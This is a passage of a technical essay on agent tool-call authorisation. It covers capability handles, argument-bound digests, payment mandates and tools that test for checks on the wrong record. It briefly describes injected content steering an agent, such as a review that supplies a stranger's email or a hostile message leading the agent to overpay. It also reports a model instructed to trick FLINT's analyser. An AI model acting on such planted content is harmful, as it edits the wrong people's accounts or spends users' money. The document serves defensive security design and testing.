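Karp (2026), *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities*, describes a subtler case in systems where a capability is a signed certificate. Bob has two certificates for the same resource, one to query it and one to update it. He calls a service that queries its first argument and updates its second. If he has to identify both arguments by the resource's name, they are identical, and he can't specify which certificate goes with which argument. The wrong pairing makes the call fail for lack of permission, which is puzzling but doesn't cause an unauthorised change. Identifying each certificate by a hash of its contents avoids the ambiguity.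 Karp took months to find this example and calls it a corner case.

Capabilities also don't control what a program does with the right reference. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves this in a small formal language where a program can't obtain a reference that it has no authority to write through. That rule stops the attack on the compiler, but not every attack on a program that already holds the reference it needs. In those cases, according to Gallo's *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), the attacker may control a value, a decision the program makes, or stored data that it uses later.

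The kettle review is an attack through a value, because it supplies a stranger's email address for the right account. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities stop every confused deputy attack, but concluded that these restrictions make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". They recommend tracking what has influenced each value, which is close to what AuthorityFlow and ToolFence do for tool calls.

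An agent that works through many steps may also collect references for unrelated jobs. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) accepts that capabilities solve the single-call case but points out that a program may hold several unrelated authorities at once. Gallo proposes a rule for combining them. Let C(a) and C(b) be the actions permitted at two earlier steps, a and b. An ordinary step e that depends directly on both may do only what both allowed:

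C(e) ⊆ C(a) ∩ C(b)

If one branch of a task may edit only account 4471 and another only account 5120, a step that uses the results of both may edit neither, even though the program's memory contains both references. Anyone who wants to combine the two permissions has to authorise that explicitly. Gallo proves that under this rule, a request's effects never exceed its own authority, as long as the system records every relevant cause and checks every protected action. This condition is hard for an agent to meet, since anything the model has read could influence its next call.

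### References that leak

In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't paste one into a message. But a language model passes values to tools as text, so any reference it handles is a string that may end up in a chat log or another agent's instructions.

This exposure is why the MCP guidance includes checking the caller's right to an identifier on every call. A server with no login, though, can check only the reference. Alexander recommends generating such references from at least 128 bits of secure randomness and limiting how long they last.

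Checking the caller gives up part of Hardy's idea, because possessing the string is no longer enough, but it prevents someone who copies the string from a log from using it.

### Acting on another person's account

Some people need to edit accounts they don't own. A parent may manage a child's account, and support staff routinely edit customers' accounts. For the parent, the shop can record the arrangement and search for accounts the caller may edit instead of accounts the caller owns. This is harder to do for support staff if their rights depend on the task they are working on.

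Suppose Omar asks for a new email address and the shop assigns his request, ticket 88, to Priya, a support worker. Staff may edit an account only while they have an open ticket for it. Priya uses an agent, and its old tool accepts an account number from any member of staff. If the model copies Maya's number from a note, the tool edits Maya's account.

The repair splits the work between two functions. When Priya opens the ticket, the application uses the first to look it up under her authority and create a handle, a random string that stands for one permitted job. The model can use only the second function, which takes the handle.

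```
# before: the model supplies the account number
def change_email(session, account_id, new_email):
    require(is_staff(session.user))
    accounts.find(id=account_id).set_email(new_email)

# after: the application runs this when Priya opens a ticket
def open_ticket(session, ticket_id):
    ticket = tickets.find(id=ticket_id, open=true,
                          assigned_to=session.user)
    if ticket is None:
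        refuse("No such ticket")
    return handles.create(account=ticket.account_id,
                          user=session.user,
                          action="change_email",
                          expires=in_minutes(10))

# after: the model calls this
def change_email(session, handle, new_email):
    job = handles.find(handle, user=session.user,
                       action="change_email")
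    if job is None or job.expired:
        refuse("Handle unknown or expired")
    accounts.find(id=job.account).set_email(new_email)
```

The account number goes from the ticket to the stored handle and from there to the write, without passing through the model. If the model reads 4471 in a note, it has no argument to put that number in. If it invents a handle, the search finds nothing. Priya's handle works only for Priya, so a copy fails in Maya's session.

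Deleting the stored entry ends the permission at once. Miller and colleagues describe a similar device for capabilities, in which Alice gives Bob a forwarder that passes his messages on to a resource. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he shared it with.

The agent may lose a handle when software shortens a long conversation, and a handle may expire before the agent finishes its work. Alexander suggests stating in the error message that the handle has expired, so the model can recover instead of repeating the same call. In the shop, the agent would ask Priya to reopen the ticket.

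Some mistakes remain possible. If Priya has two tickets open in one conversation, the model can swap their handles and change the wrong customer's address. This isn't parameter confusion, because she has the right to edit both accounts. Random strings make such a swap hard to spot, so the tool should show Priya the account holder's name before it writes. If a supervisor reassigned the ticket during the ten minutes, the handle would keep working unless the tool checked the ticket again when it writes. And if the shop attached ticket 88 to an account because a stranger claimed to own it, the handle would lead to the wrong person's account.

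Priya's agent might pass part of the job to a second agent working under her login, which could then do anything the handle allows. *DelegateGuard* (2026) deals with this by tying each capability to a particular holder and purpose and limiting how far agents may pass it on. An agent then can't grant broader authority than it received, or keep using authority that someone has withdrawn further up the chain.

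## Binding a permission to exact arguments

When a gateway checks a call and a separate tool server carries it out, the gateway's permission must accompany the call. If that permission contains only the word "allowed", the tool server can't determine which account the gateway checked, and the agent could attach the permission to a call for any account.

Binding makes a permission valid only for the exact target, operation and arguments that were checked. CommitGate's reservations and Priya's handle both do this with a stored entry that the tool looks up. The gateway can also compute a short code from the arguments and send it to the tool server, which checks it independently.

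### A digest over Maya's request

Suppose the gateway has confirmed that Maya owns account 4471. It writes the permitted change as one line of text, with an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number that works only once:

```json
{"account_id":4471,"expires":"2026-12-05T10:05:00Z","new_email":"maya@new.example","nonce":"7302915548","operation":"change_email"}
```

The gateway then computes a keyed digest of this line, a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key. The gateway and the tool server share the key, and the model has no access to it. The gateway gives the agent a permit containing the digest, the expiry time and the nonce.

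The tool server rebuilds the line from the values it is about to use:

```
def change_email(account_id, new_email, permit):
    line = fixed_form(operation="change_email",
                      account_id=account_id,
                      new_email=new_email,
                      expires=permit.expires,
                      nonce=permit.nonce)
    require(keyed_digest(key, line) == permit.digest)
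    require(now() < permit.expires)
    in_one_transaction:
        use_up(permit.nonce)        # fails if already used
        accounts.find(id=account_id).set_email(new_email)
```

If the agent sends 4471 and the right address, the digests match. If it sends 4472, one byte of the line changes, so the tool server computes a different digest and refuses the call. The agent can't compute a matching digest without the key. Changing the address or the expiry time fails in the same way, and a second use fails because the nonce has already been used.

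The tool server must build the line from the arguments it will use to execute the call. If it instead verified a copy of the arguments carried in the permit, a call could pass the check with a genuine copy naming 4471 and then execute with 4472, as in the signature wrapping attack on SAML.

The digest also can't correct a bad check. If the gateway compared only the username with the session and then signed all the arguments of the failing call, it would produce a valid permit for account 4472. The gateway has to check the account number it signs.

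Some proposals bind less than this. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, recommends a signed record containing a hash of the user's request, the declared operation and a session identifier. The tool checks the signature and confirms that the operation matches. This would stop an agent from changing an email address when the user had asked only for a document summary, but it would not stop the failing call, because Maya did ask for a change of address and only the account number is wrong.

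### Why both sides need the same bytes

A digest depends on every byte, including spaces. Python's standard JSON writer puts a space after each colon and comma, while JavaScript's does not. If the gateway used one and the tool server the other, every legitimate request would fail.

A home-made format can cause a worse problem. Suppose the shop joined the account number to the email address with nothing between them. Account 447 with the address "1maya@new.example" would produce the same text as account 4471 with "maya@new.example". The owner of account 447 could then get a permit for their own account and use it on Maya's.

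Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a fixed form for JSON that avoids both problems. The main rules are:

- Sort the field names, including those inside nested objects, but keep lists in their original order.
- Leave out spaces between the parts.
- Write each number in one way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
- Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.
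- Reject repeated field names, and stop with an error on invalid text or numbers.

The requirement to stop matters because the bypass of ruby-saml relied on a conversion step that returned empty text when it failed.

The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,992. An account number one higher would round down to it, so the two accounts would have the same line and digest. If the tool server kept the exact number for its database search, a permit for one account would work on the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text, which preserves every digit.

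The scheme also leaves text unchanged. An accented letter can be one character or a plain letter followed by an accent, and the two forms give different digests even though they look identical. Dates can fail in a similar way. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a parser changes a time ending in "10Z" to one ending in "10.000Z", so the digests no longer match. These failures are inconvenient but safe, because the tool refuses the call.

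RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard. A developer can avoid the problem by signing the original bytes and having the tool server parse only those bytes. But a fixed form keeps the signed data as ordinary JSON, which people can read in a log.

### Access tokens that name the action

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account at another service. Its tokens usually carry scopes, which are too coarse for many decisions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, give the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. Their standard adds a field, `authorization_details`, that can describe such an action. For Maya's request it might contain:

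```json
{
  "type": "account_change",
  "actions": ["change_email"],
  "identifier": "4471",
  "new_email": "maya@new.example"
}
```

The application sends this description to an authorisation server, which asks the user to agree and then issues a token. The server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. It must also make the approved details available to the service that holds the account, either inside the token or in reply to a query. That service then has to compare the approved details with the call.

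The standard leaves much of that comparison to each service, because the meaning of a field depends on the service. By default, an object that lists two actions and two kinds of data permits every combination. If the shop put accounts 4471 and 4473 in one object with two new addresses, the token could allow either address on either account. Using a separate object for each change keeps each account paired with its own new address.

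Relevant values can also be outside `authorization_details`. In a sample payment token, that field contains the amount and the payee, but the account to be debited is in a separate field because the user chose it during approval. A bank that compared only `authorization_details` would not notice if the money came from the wrong account.

Someone could alter the details if they pass through the user's browser on the way to the authorisation server. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require applications to protect the details wherever tampering is a concern, for example by signing the request. The sample token lasts an hour, and the standard doesn't limit a token to one use, so the bank needs its own way to stop a repeated payment.

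These tokens are also harder to use with unfamiliar applications. Zehavi (2026) notes that the standard has no way to publish a description of each type, so developers have to agree on the fields separately. His draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a way to publish these descriptions.

### Payment codes in European law

European banks already have to bind approvals to two arguments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) covers strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces a code that the bank may accept only once. For online payments, the regulation adds a rule called dynamic linking:

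- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- Any change to either must make the code invalid.
- The bank must protect the information shown to the payer from alteration.

The regulation permits one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. A keyed digest over the amount and payee would be one way to meet the second and third requirements.

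Batch payments are harder to bind. When a company approves one file of payments to many suppliers, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees, but the rule doesn't explicitly require it to be specific to each payee's amount. If a company approved €100 for one supplier and €900 for another, a code covering only the total and the two names would still match after someone swapped the amounts. A digest over the whole file would catch the swap.

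A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) raised the difficulty of linking a code to a file with thousands of account numbers. Computing a digest of such a file is easy, but it is harder to show a person thousands of payments in a way they can check.

The European Union is replacing the law behind these rules. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. In early November, Parliament had not yet voted and the regulation was not yet law.

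Under the Council's text, an agent can't avoid strong authentication by presenting a purchase as merchant-initiated. According to Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request doesn't qualify as merchant-initiated. A charge under a standing mandate that the customer gives the merchant still can.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

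The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for purchases made by AI agents. Google launched it with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Its approvals are signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods, and a payment mandate authorises payment for them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the sequence for a user who is present:

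1. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs a record of it.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model.
3. The user sees the final order there and approves it.
4. The provider of the payment method checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The merchant hashes the order it signed, confirms that the result matches the hash in the checkout mandate, and starts the payment.

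Both mandates contain a hash of the same order, so an agent can't use approval for a kettle to buy a television, even at the same price. Because the parties use digital signatures, they can verify an approval without holding the key that created it. The tool server in Maya's example does hold the shared key, so it could forge permits.

AP2 also requires each program to match the exact version label of a mandate's format, so that no program interprets an old field under a new definition. All verification must happen in ordinary code.

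AP2 is still at an early stage. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates version 0.2 to April 2026. The protocol moved that month to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. At the end of July, Lumar's *AP2* still described adoption as "early pilots". AP2 supports payment cards, with bank transfers planned for later.

Card companies are working on a related problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, was developing a way to share what a customer had authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information.

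### What the digest leaves out

A digest protects only the values that go into it. Suppose the shop's software also serves other shops, and a header on each request selects which shop's database to use. Account 4471 might be Maya's in one database and a stranger's in another, but the digest in the worked example would match in both because it doesn't include the header.

Other omissions have similar effects:

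| Missing from the digest | How the same digest could permit a different action | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A default value | An update makes the tool change the billing address too unless told otherwise | Fill in all defaults before computing the digest |
| The tenant header | The same account number selects a row in another shop's database | Include the tenant that the tool uses to choose the database |
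| The working environment | "Delete the folder `old`" runs in another folder or on another machine | Include the full path, the machine and any settings that affect the command |
| The tool's version | New code gives an existing argument a different effect | Include a hash of the approved code |

Defaults are easy to overlook because the request looks complete without them. Rundgren and colleagues cite JSON's lack of default values as one reason their scheme should avoid the problems of older XML signatures. Tool schemas bring defaults back, as the mismatches among MCP servers showed, so the gateway and the tool server have to fill in the same values before either computes a digest.

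The tool server must also build the line from the values that the action will use. If it took the tenant name for the line from the arguments but chose the database from the header, the digest would match and the wrong row could still change. Similarly, the gateway should resolve a username such as "maya" and bind the account number, because a permit for the username leaves the tool to search for the account again.

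If the digest covers the tool's code, updating the tool invalidates every existing permit. That is tolerable when a permit lasts five minutes, because the agent can request another, but it would be more disruptive for an approval meant to last a month.

### When the signer can't see what is signed

Even a complete digest doesn't help if the person approving it is shown something other than what it covers. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several of Bybit's staff had to sign each transaction from the wallet involved, and they signed this one believing it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

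The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found malicious code in the website of Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet. The code altered the transaction during signing and would activate only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably a test. Verichains, a second investigator, dated the code's arrival to 19 February. The transaction that the staff signed replaced the program controlling the wallet, which gave the thieves control of its contents. About two minutes after the transaction went through, someone removed the code from the website. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

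What the staff saw differed from what they signed. Their signatures were valid for the transaction that took effect, so checking the signed bytes against the executed bytes would have found nothing wrong. The staff were entitled to control that wallet, so this wasn't parameter confusion.

The European rule on protecting the payer's display is aimed at this gap. AP2's display rule only excludes language models from the trusted surface, so Safe's website, which was ordinary code, would have satisfied it. The display also has to be independent of any program that could have altered the request.

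A separate device can decode the bytes it is about to sign and show the result in words. Showing only a hash or a long code is little use, since few people could tell from it what a transaction does. When the shop asks for Maya's approval, the screen should therefore show "change the email address on account 4471 to maya@new.example". It should take this text from the line that the shop will sign, because a summary written by the agent could describe a different change.

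### Exact values and limits

Exact binding can block changes that everyone wants. Suppose Maya approves the purchase of a kettle for $42, and the merchant corrects the price to $41 before the agent pays. The order's hash has changed, so her approval no longer works, although she would presumably be happy to pay less. If she has gone to bed, the agent can't finish the purchase.

One answer is to bind limits in place of some of the exact values. Maya could approve this model of kettle, from this merchant, for up to $50. The permission then covers a set of possible purchases:

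S = {purchases p : item(p) = kettle, merchant(p) = the chosen shop, price(p) ≤ $50}

If the payer doesn't know the final amount at the start, the European Commission's regulation requires the authentication to be specific to the maximum amount they accepted. It also lets banks skip strong authentication for later payments to a payee on the customer's trusted list, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee.

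For purchases made while the user is away, AP2 has the user sign an "open" mandate containing constraints and the agent's public key. Once the agent has found a suitable order, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order. The merchant checks the hash of the order and tests the order against every constraint. The final payment is still bound to exact values, but the agent chooses them rather than the user.

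Maya gives up control over that choice. An agent that has read a hostile message could pay $50 for the $42 kettle, and the limit would allow it. The loss of control grows with the size of the task. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a holiday under $3,000 and so approves a budget, but not every choice within it. The protocol it describes stops an agent at higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

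A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. If an agent could use Maya's $50 permission ten times, it could spend $500. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A merchant can't know whether the agent has already used the mandate at another shop. The card network or payment method provider sees more of the payments, so it is better placed to refuse a second use.

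Limits also make disputes harder to settle. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects arguments over whether a user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing of a payment. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) asks what should happen when an authorised agent produces an unauthorised outcome. An exact mandate would resolve much of this because it records what the user approved. An open mandate records only that the purchase was within the constraints, and that purchase may be far from what the user had in mind.

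A limit is reasonable for a value like a price, where a small difference does little harm and the maximum loss is known in advance. It is a poor choice for a value that selects the target. Maya owns accounts 4471 and 4473, but a permission covering 4471 to 4473 would also include 4472, which is Omar's.

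## Testing whether the checked account is the changed account

A permit, a handle or a narrower search prevents the failing call only in the functions where a developer has added it. The shop also has to find any function that still checks one account and changes another, and ordinary tests probably won't reveal it. A typical test logs in as Maya, calls `change_email` with "maya" and 4471, and confirms that her address has changed. Both identifiers lead to the same account, so the test passes whichever one the check and the write each use.

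A test that replaces both identifiers with Omar's misses the fault too, because the check refuses the call.

### A test with two accounts

The test has to set each identifier separately. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends using at least two users who own different objects, which also saves the tester from guessing the names of other people's objects. For `change_email`, the tester creates accounts for Maya and Omar, logs in as Maya and tries all four combinations:

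| Username | Account number | Correct result | Fault that could change Omar's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "maya" | 4471 | Maya's address changes | None of those below |
| "maya" | 4472 | Nothing changes | The check reads the username, but the write uses the number |
| "omar" | 4471 | Nothing changes | The check reads the number, but the write uses the username |
| "omar" | 4472 | Nothing changes | There is no check, or the check takes the caller's identity from the username |

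The shop's faulty function gives the wrong result only in the second row. Testing a function with n identifying fields takes 2ⁿ calls, so a function that reads one account from the web address, another from the body and a tenant from a header needs eight. Omitting each optional field and sending each field twice with different values are also worth testing.

The tester should call the tool directly instead of asking the agent to make the change. The model would usually fill in Maya's own number, so most runs through the chat would only repeat the first row.

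To judge the result, the test compares the accounts table before and after the call:

```
def test_maya_with_omars_number():
    before = accounts.copy_all()
    call_as("maya", change_email,
            username="maya", account_id=4472,
            new_email="test-7@new.example")
    assert accounts.copy_all() == before
```

The new address must not already be in the table, or a write to the wrong account could leave the data unchanged. Comparing the whole table also reveals a change to a third account.

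The tool's reply is a poor substitute for this comparison. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) reports replies that were misleading in both directions. An employee management system responded to an unauthorised request on another user's record with a redirect and no clear sign of success. A WordPress shop plugin reported success for a customer number that didn't exist, although it had updated nothing.

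The tool BACFuzz automates the database comparison for web applications written in PHP. It swaps identifiers in requests, records the database commands that each request causes, and labels them with that request's own ID. It then checks whether the swapped value appears in the part of a command that selects which rows to change. BACFuzz found 16 of 17 known access-control flaws and 26 new ones.

BACFuzz missed a flaw in the shop software PrestaShop because the request named a module, "statsbestcustomers", while the database command used the module's number, 64. Both values referred to the same record, but BACFuzz compared only their text. It also raised a false alarm in OpenCart because the value 1 from a request happened to appear in an unrelated command.

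### Testing a running interface under several identities

*AuthProbe* describes a scanner that needs no access to the source code or database. It works from an OpenAPI document, which is a machine-readable list of the requests that a service accepts:

1. It finds each pair of web addresses where one lists records and the other returns a single record.
2. Using the credentials of two or more test users, it lists the records that each user can see and treats them as that user's own.
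3. It fetches each record as its owner.
4. It requests the same record with another user's credentials.
5. It reports a leak if the reply indicates success and contains a record with the requested identifier.

AuthProbe also tries neighbouring record numbers and sends requests without logging in. Its developer, Jay Barach, tested it on two small recruitment services that he wrote for the test. One reproduced a 2025 flaw in the hiring platform McHire that let researchers read other applicants' details by counting down through the applicant numbers. The other was a repaired version.

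In a test with two users who had three job applications each, AuthProbe reported seven high-severity findings on the faulty service and none on the repaired one. Six came from one user reading the other's applications, and the seventh came from trying neighbouring numbers. A scan with 50 applications per user took about a tenth of a second. These results show that the method works on the flaw it was built to find, but not how often it would succeed on real services.

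AuthProbe would not find the fault in `change_email`, because it only reads records and puts only one identifier in each request. It would also miss a related fault, in which a service checks one record and returns another, because it ignores replies that contain the wrong identifier to avoid false alarms.

In *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) extended the testing tool EvoMaster to cover writes. A successful write to someone else's record doesn't prove a fault, because an administrator, a forum moderator or a parent may be allowed to change it. Few services have a formal statement of who may do what, so EvoMaster has to rely on inconsistencies in how a service enforces access. For example, it reports a likely fault if a service forbids a user to delete a record but lets the same user replace it.

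The shop's tester doesn't have this difficulty, because they already know the rule that Maya may not edit Omar's account. EvoMaster also identifies this kind of fault by the reply's status code, which can show that a write succeeded but not which record it changed.

### FLINT and a check that always passes

A test covers only the calls its writer thought to make. Source code analysis can cover more. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues presented FLINT, a detector that combines a language model with a conventional program analyser. Unlike the detector used on MCP servers, FLINT compares the record covered by a check with the record the code then accesses.

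One flaw it found was in a business-intelligence platform, whose users create access tokens so that their scripts can log in. In simplified form, the function for deleting a token was:

```
def delete_token(session, token_id):
    description = {owner: session.user,
                   organisation: session.organisation,
                   id: token_id}
    require(may_delete(session.user, description))
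    tokens.delete(id=token_id)
```

If Maya asks to delete Omar's token, the check receives a description that gives his token's identifier but names her as the owner. She is allowed to delete her own tokens, so the check passes, and the last line deletes Omar's token. Here, c(q) is a token that exists only in the description, and e(q) is Omar's real token.

Yang and colleagues confirmed the flaw using two accounts with the lowest role. One user could delete the other's token but couldn't replace it, because the replace function searched only the caller's own tokens. An attacker would first have to learn the token's identifier.

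The check is easy to mistake for a sound one because it uses the right library, names the right action and stops the request when the check fails. When the researchers showed the code to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the language model that FLINT uses, and asked for authorisation flaws, it reported none.

FLINT accepts a check only if it comes before the access on every path through the code and meets four conditions:

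- It acts for the authenticated caller.
- It concerns the record that the code accesses.
- It ends the request if it fails.
- It is strong enough for the operation, so permission to read a record doesn't allow deleting it.

The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. The model finds the functions that handle requests. For each one, it lists the records that the request selects, the places where the code accesses them and the checks that seem to restrict the caller. It has to quote a line of code for each access and check, and it gives no verdict.
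2. The analyser confirms the quoted checks and traces each value in them to its origin, such as the session, the request, a stored record or a constant.
3. The analyser follows the branches of the code to see whether a valid check comes before each access.
4. If an access has no valid check, the analyser tells the model what is missing. The model can point to another check, which the analyser then verifies, or describe an attack.

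In the token function, the owner and organisation come from the session and the identifier comes from the request. The check uses nothing from the stored token, so its result can't depend on who owns that token. The model cited this check to defend the deletion, and the analyser rejected that defence. The same reasoning should reveal the flaw in `change_email`, whose check compares a username from the request with the session and uses nothing from the account that the tool finds by number.

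The model can therefore flag an access as suspect but can't clear one. A false alarm wastes a developer's time, but if the model could clear an access by inventing a safeguard, the report would omit a real flaw.

Yang and colleagues prove that the analyser never clears an access on the basis of an unverified check. It grants authority only for checks it has verified, and where two branches of the code meet, it keeps only the authority established on both. The proof assumes, among other things, that any permission function the analyser accepts actually decides whether the caller may access the record.

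### What FLINT found and missed

Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 57 popular open-source applications. It found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of them, and the researchers confirmed each with a working exploit on a local copy. In 41 cases the application checked the wrong object, and in 40 it made no check. The 41 cases are the closest match to parameter confusion, but they aren't a count of it, because 82 of the 112 vulnerabilities only let an attacker read data.

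The researchers measured detection and false alarms on 69 pairs of code versions, each with one version from before a developer fixed a flaw and one from after. The table gives averages across the 35 projects. A method distinguishes a pair if it flags the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
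| The model alone | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT, most confident findings | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

FLINT found far more vulnerabilities than the model alone when both had the same code excerpts, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the repaired versions, often because it could not verify the new check. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, which used the same model with access to the whole project, both distinguished more vulnerable versions from their repaired counterparts than FLINT did. The gap between 85.2% and 46.7% is therefore not a good measure of FLINT's advantage over a language model that can explore the code. Claude Code cost four to five times as much per function as FLINT.

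FLINT did better at identifying the right cause. It located the access that an attacker would exploit in 28 of 41 other vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex CLI. That comparison may favour FLINT, since its developers had found those vulnerabilities themselves. They also improved FLINT while running it on the test collections, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code.

Verification contributed most to telling vulnerable code from repaired code. When the researchers trusted nearly all the checks the model quoted, the share of vulnerable and repaired pairs they could tell apart fell from 62.8% to 38.8%. When they ignored a check's position, detection fell from 85.2% to 72.5%, because checks that came too late or were on another branch then counted. Switching to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reduced the share of pairs told apart to 29.6%. The larger model more often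 listed no accesses, and the researchers had written their prompts for the smaller one.

On five whole applications, FLINT reported a definite flaw in 385 of 786 request handlers. Few teams could investigate that many, so FLINT ranks its findings. The researchers read all 24 findings in the group where the model had also described an attack. They judged eight to be real or plausible, seven to have little impact and nine to be mistaken.

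The researchers also tried to trick the analyser. Under the final set of rules, none of 2,926 false claims cleared an access known to be unguarded, and neither did any of the roughly 50,000 claims from a model instructed to get accesses approved. The first attempt, against an earlier version, cleared three of 34 known vulnerabilities, and a later attempt found a gap after the researchers had declared the analyser final, so more gaps may remain.

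FLINT never evaluates an access that the model leaves off its list, so it missed two known flaws, one of them a case of mass assignment like the one in GitHub's key form. The list can also change between runs. A second run on the same pairs flagged 34 fixed versions instead of 21.

### Comparing the two records during the write

The shop can also compare the checked account with the changed account every time a tool writes. This is useful in older code that is hard to rewrite around a single reference. The function logs both accounts under one request number and undoes the write if they differ:

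```
def change_email(session, username, account_id, new_email):
    request = new_request_number()
    checked = accounts.find(username=username)
    require(may_edit(session.user, checked))
    log(request, checked=checked.id)
    in_one_transaction:
        changed = accounts.update(id=account_id,
                                  email=new_email)
        log(request, changed=changed.ids)
        require(changed.ids == [checked.id])  # failure undoes the write
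```

For the failing call, the log records 4471 as the account checked and 4472 as the account changed. The last line fails, and the database restores Omar's address. The log has to be stored outside the transaction, or the database will erase the second entry along with the write.

Both entries must be account numbers found by looking up the records. If the log contained the text of the request instead, "maya" and 4471 would look like a mismatch even though they refer to the same account. For a batch, every changed account must be among those checked. If all tools write through shared code that makes this comparison, that code also stops a write that had no check, because the list of checked accounts is empty.

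When an application writes to a database, the write may set off triggers, which are rules that run automatically and can make further changes. The update command may not report those changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which holds a database transaction open and records all writes to a listed set of tables, including those made by triggers. It compares these writes with the changes the application approved beforehand and undoes everything if they differ. In one example, the application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a trigger also adds a notification, so EffectMatch undoes both changes.

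In tests on 15 tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 45 correct runs and rejected all 144 in which the researchers had caused a wrong result, such as a missing row or an altered value. On three of those tasks, the researchers also tried a checker that examined only the submitted database commands. It accepted all 27 faulty runs because the commands hadn't changed.

One EffectMatch setting compares only the table, the type of operation and the number of writes. It would accept the failing call, because changing Omar's row instead of Maya's is still one update to the accounts table. The shop would need the setting that compares individual records and their values. In local tests on business tasks, EffectMatch added about a millisecond to each run, excluding the model's own time.

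An outside service may not let the shop hold a write open. *KedgeFlow* (2026) distinguishes three levels of protection: checking as part of the write, rechecking just before sending the request, and observing the result afterwards. At the last level, the software detects the error only after the wrong account has changed. In a trial with GitHub, EffectMatch could stop the steps that depended on a mismatched result, but it couldn't undo the change.

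A strict comparison also refuses harmless mismatches, such as a call that checks Maya's account 4471 and changes her other account, 4473. The shop could first log mismatches without refusing them, to see whether any legitimate calls depend on them, but wrong writes would go through in the meantime.

The methods detect different faults. The table applies when the two-account test compares database records and the comparison during the write covers every tool.

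| Fault | Two-account test | AuthProbe | FLINT | Comparison during the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fields select different accounts for the check and the write | Yes | No | Usually, if it has the code for both | Yes |
| Two parsers keep different copies of a repeated field | Only if a test repeats the field | No | Probably not, because the application's code may not show which copy each parser keeps | Yes |
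| A tool shows a record without checking who owns it | Only if the test also examines the reply | Yes, if it can list the records | Usually | No, because nothing changes |
| The check takes the caller's name from the arguments | Yes | No | Usually | No, because it checks and changes the same account |

None of these methods would reliably detect that Maya had withdrawn her approval just before the write, or that the new address on her own account came from the kettle review.
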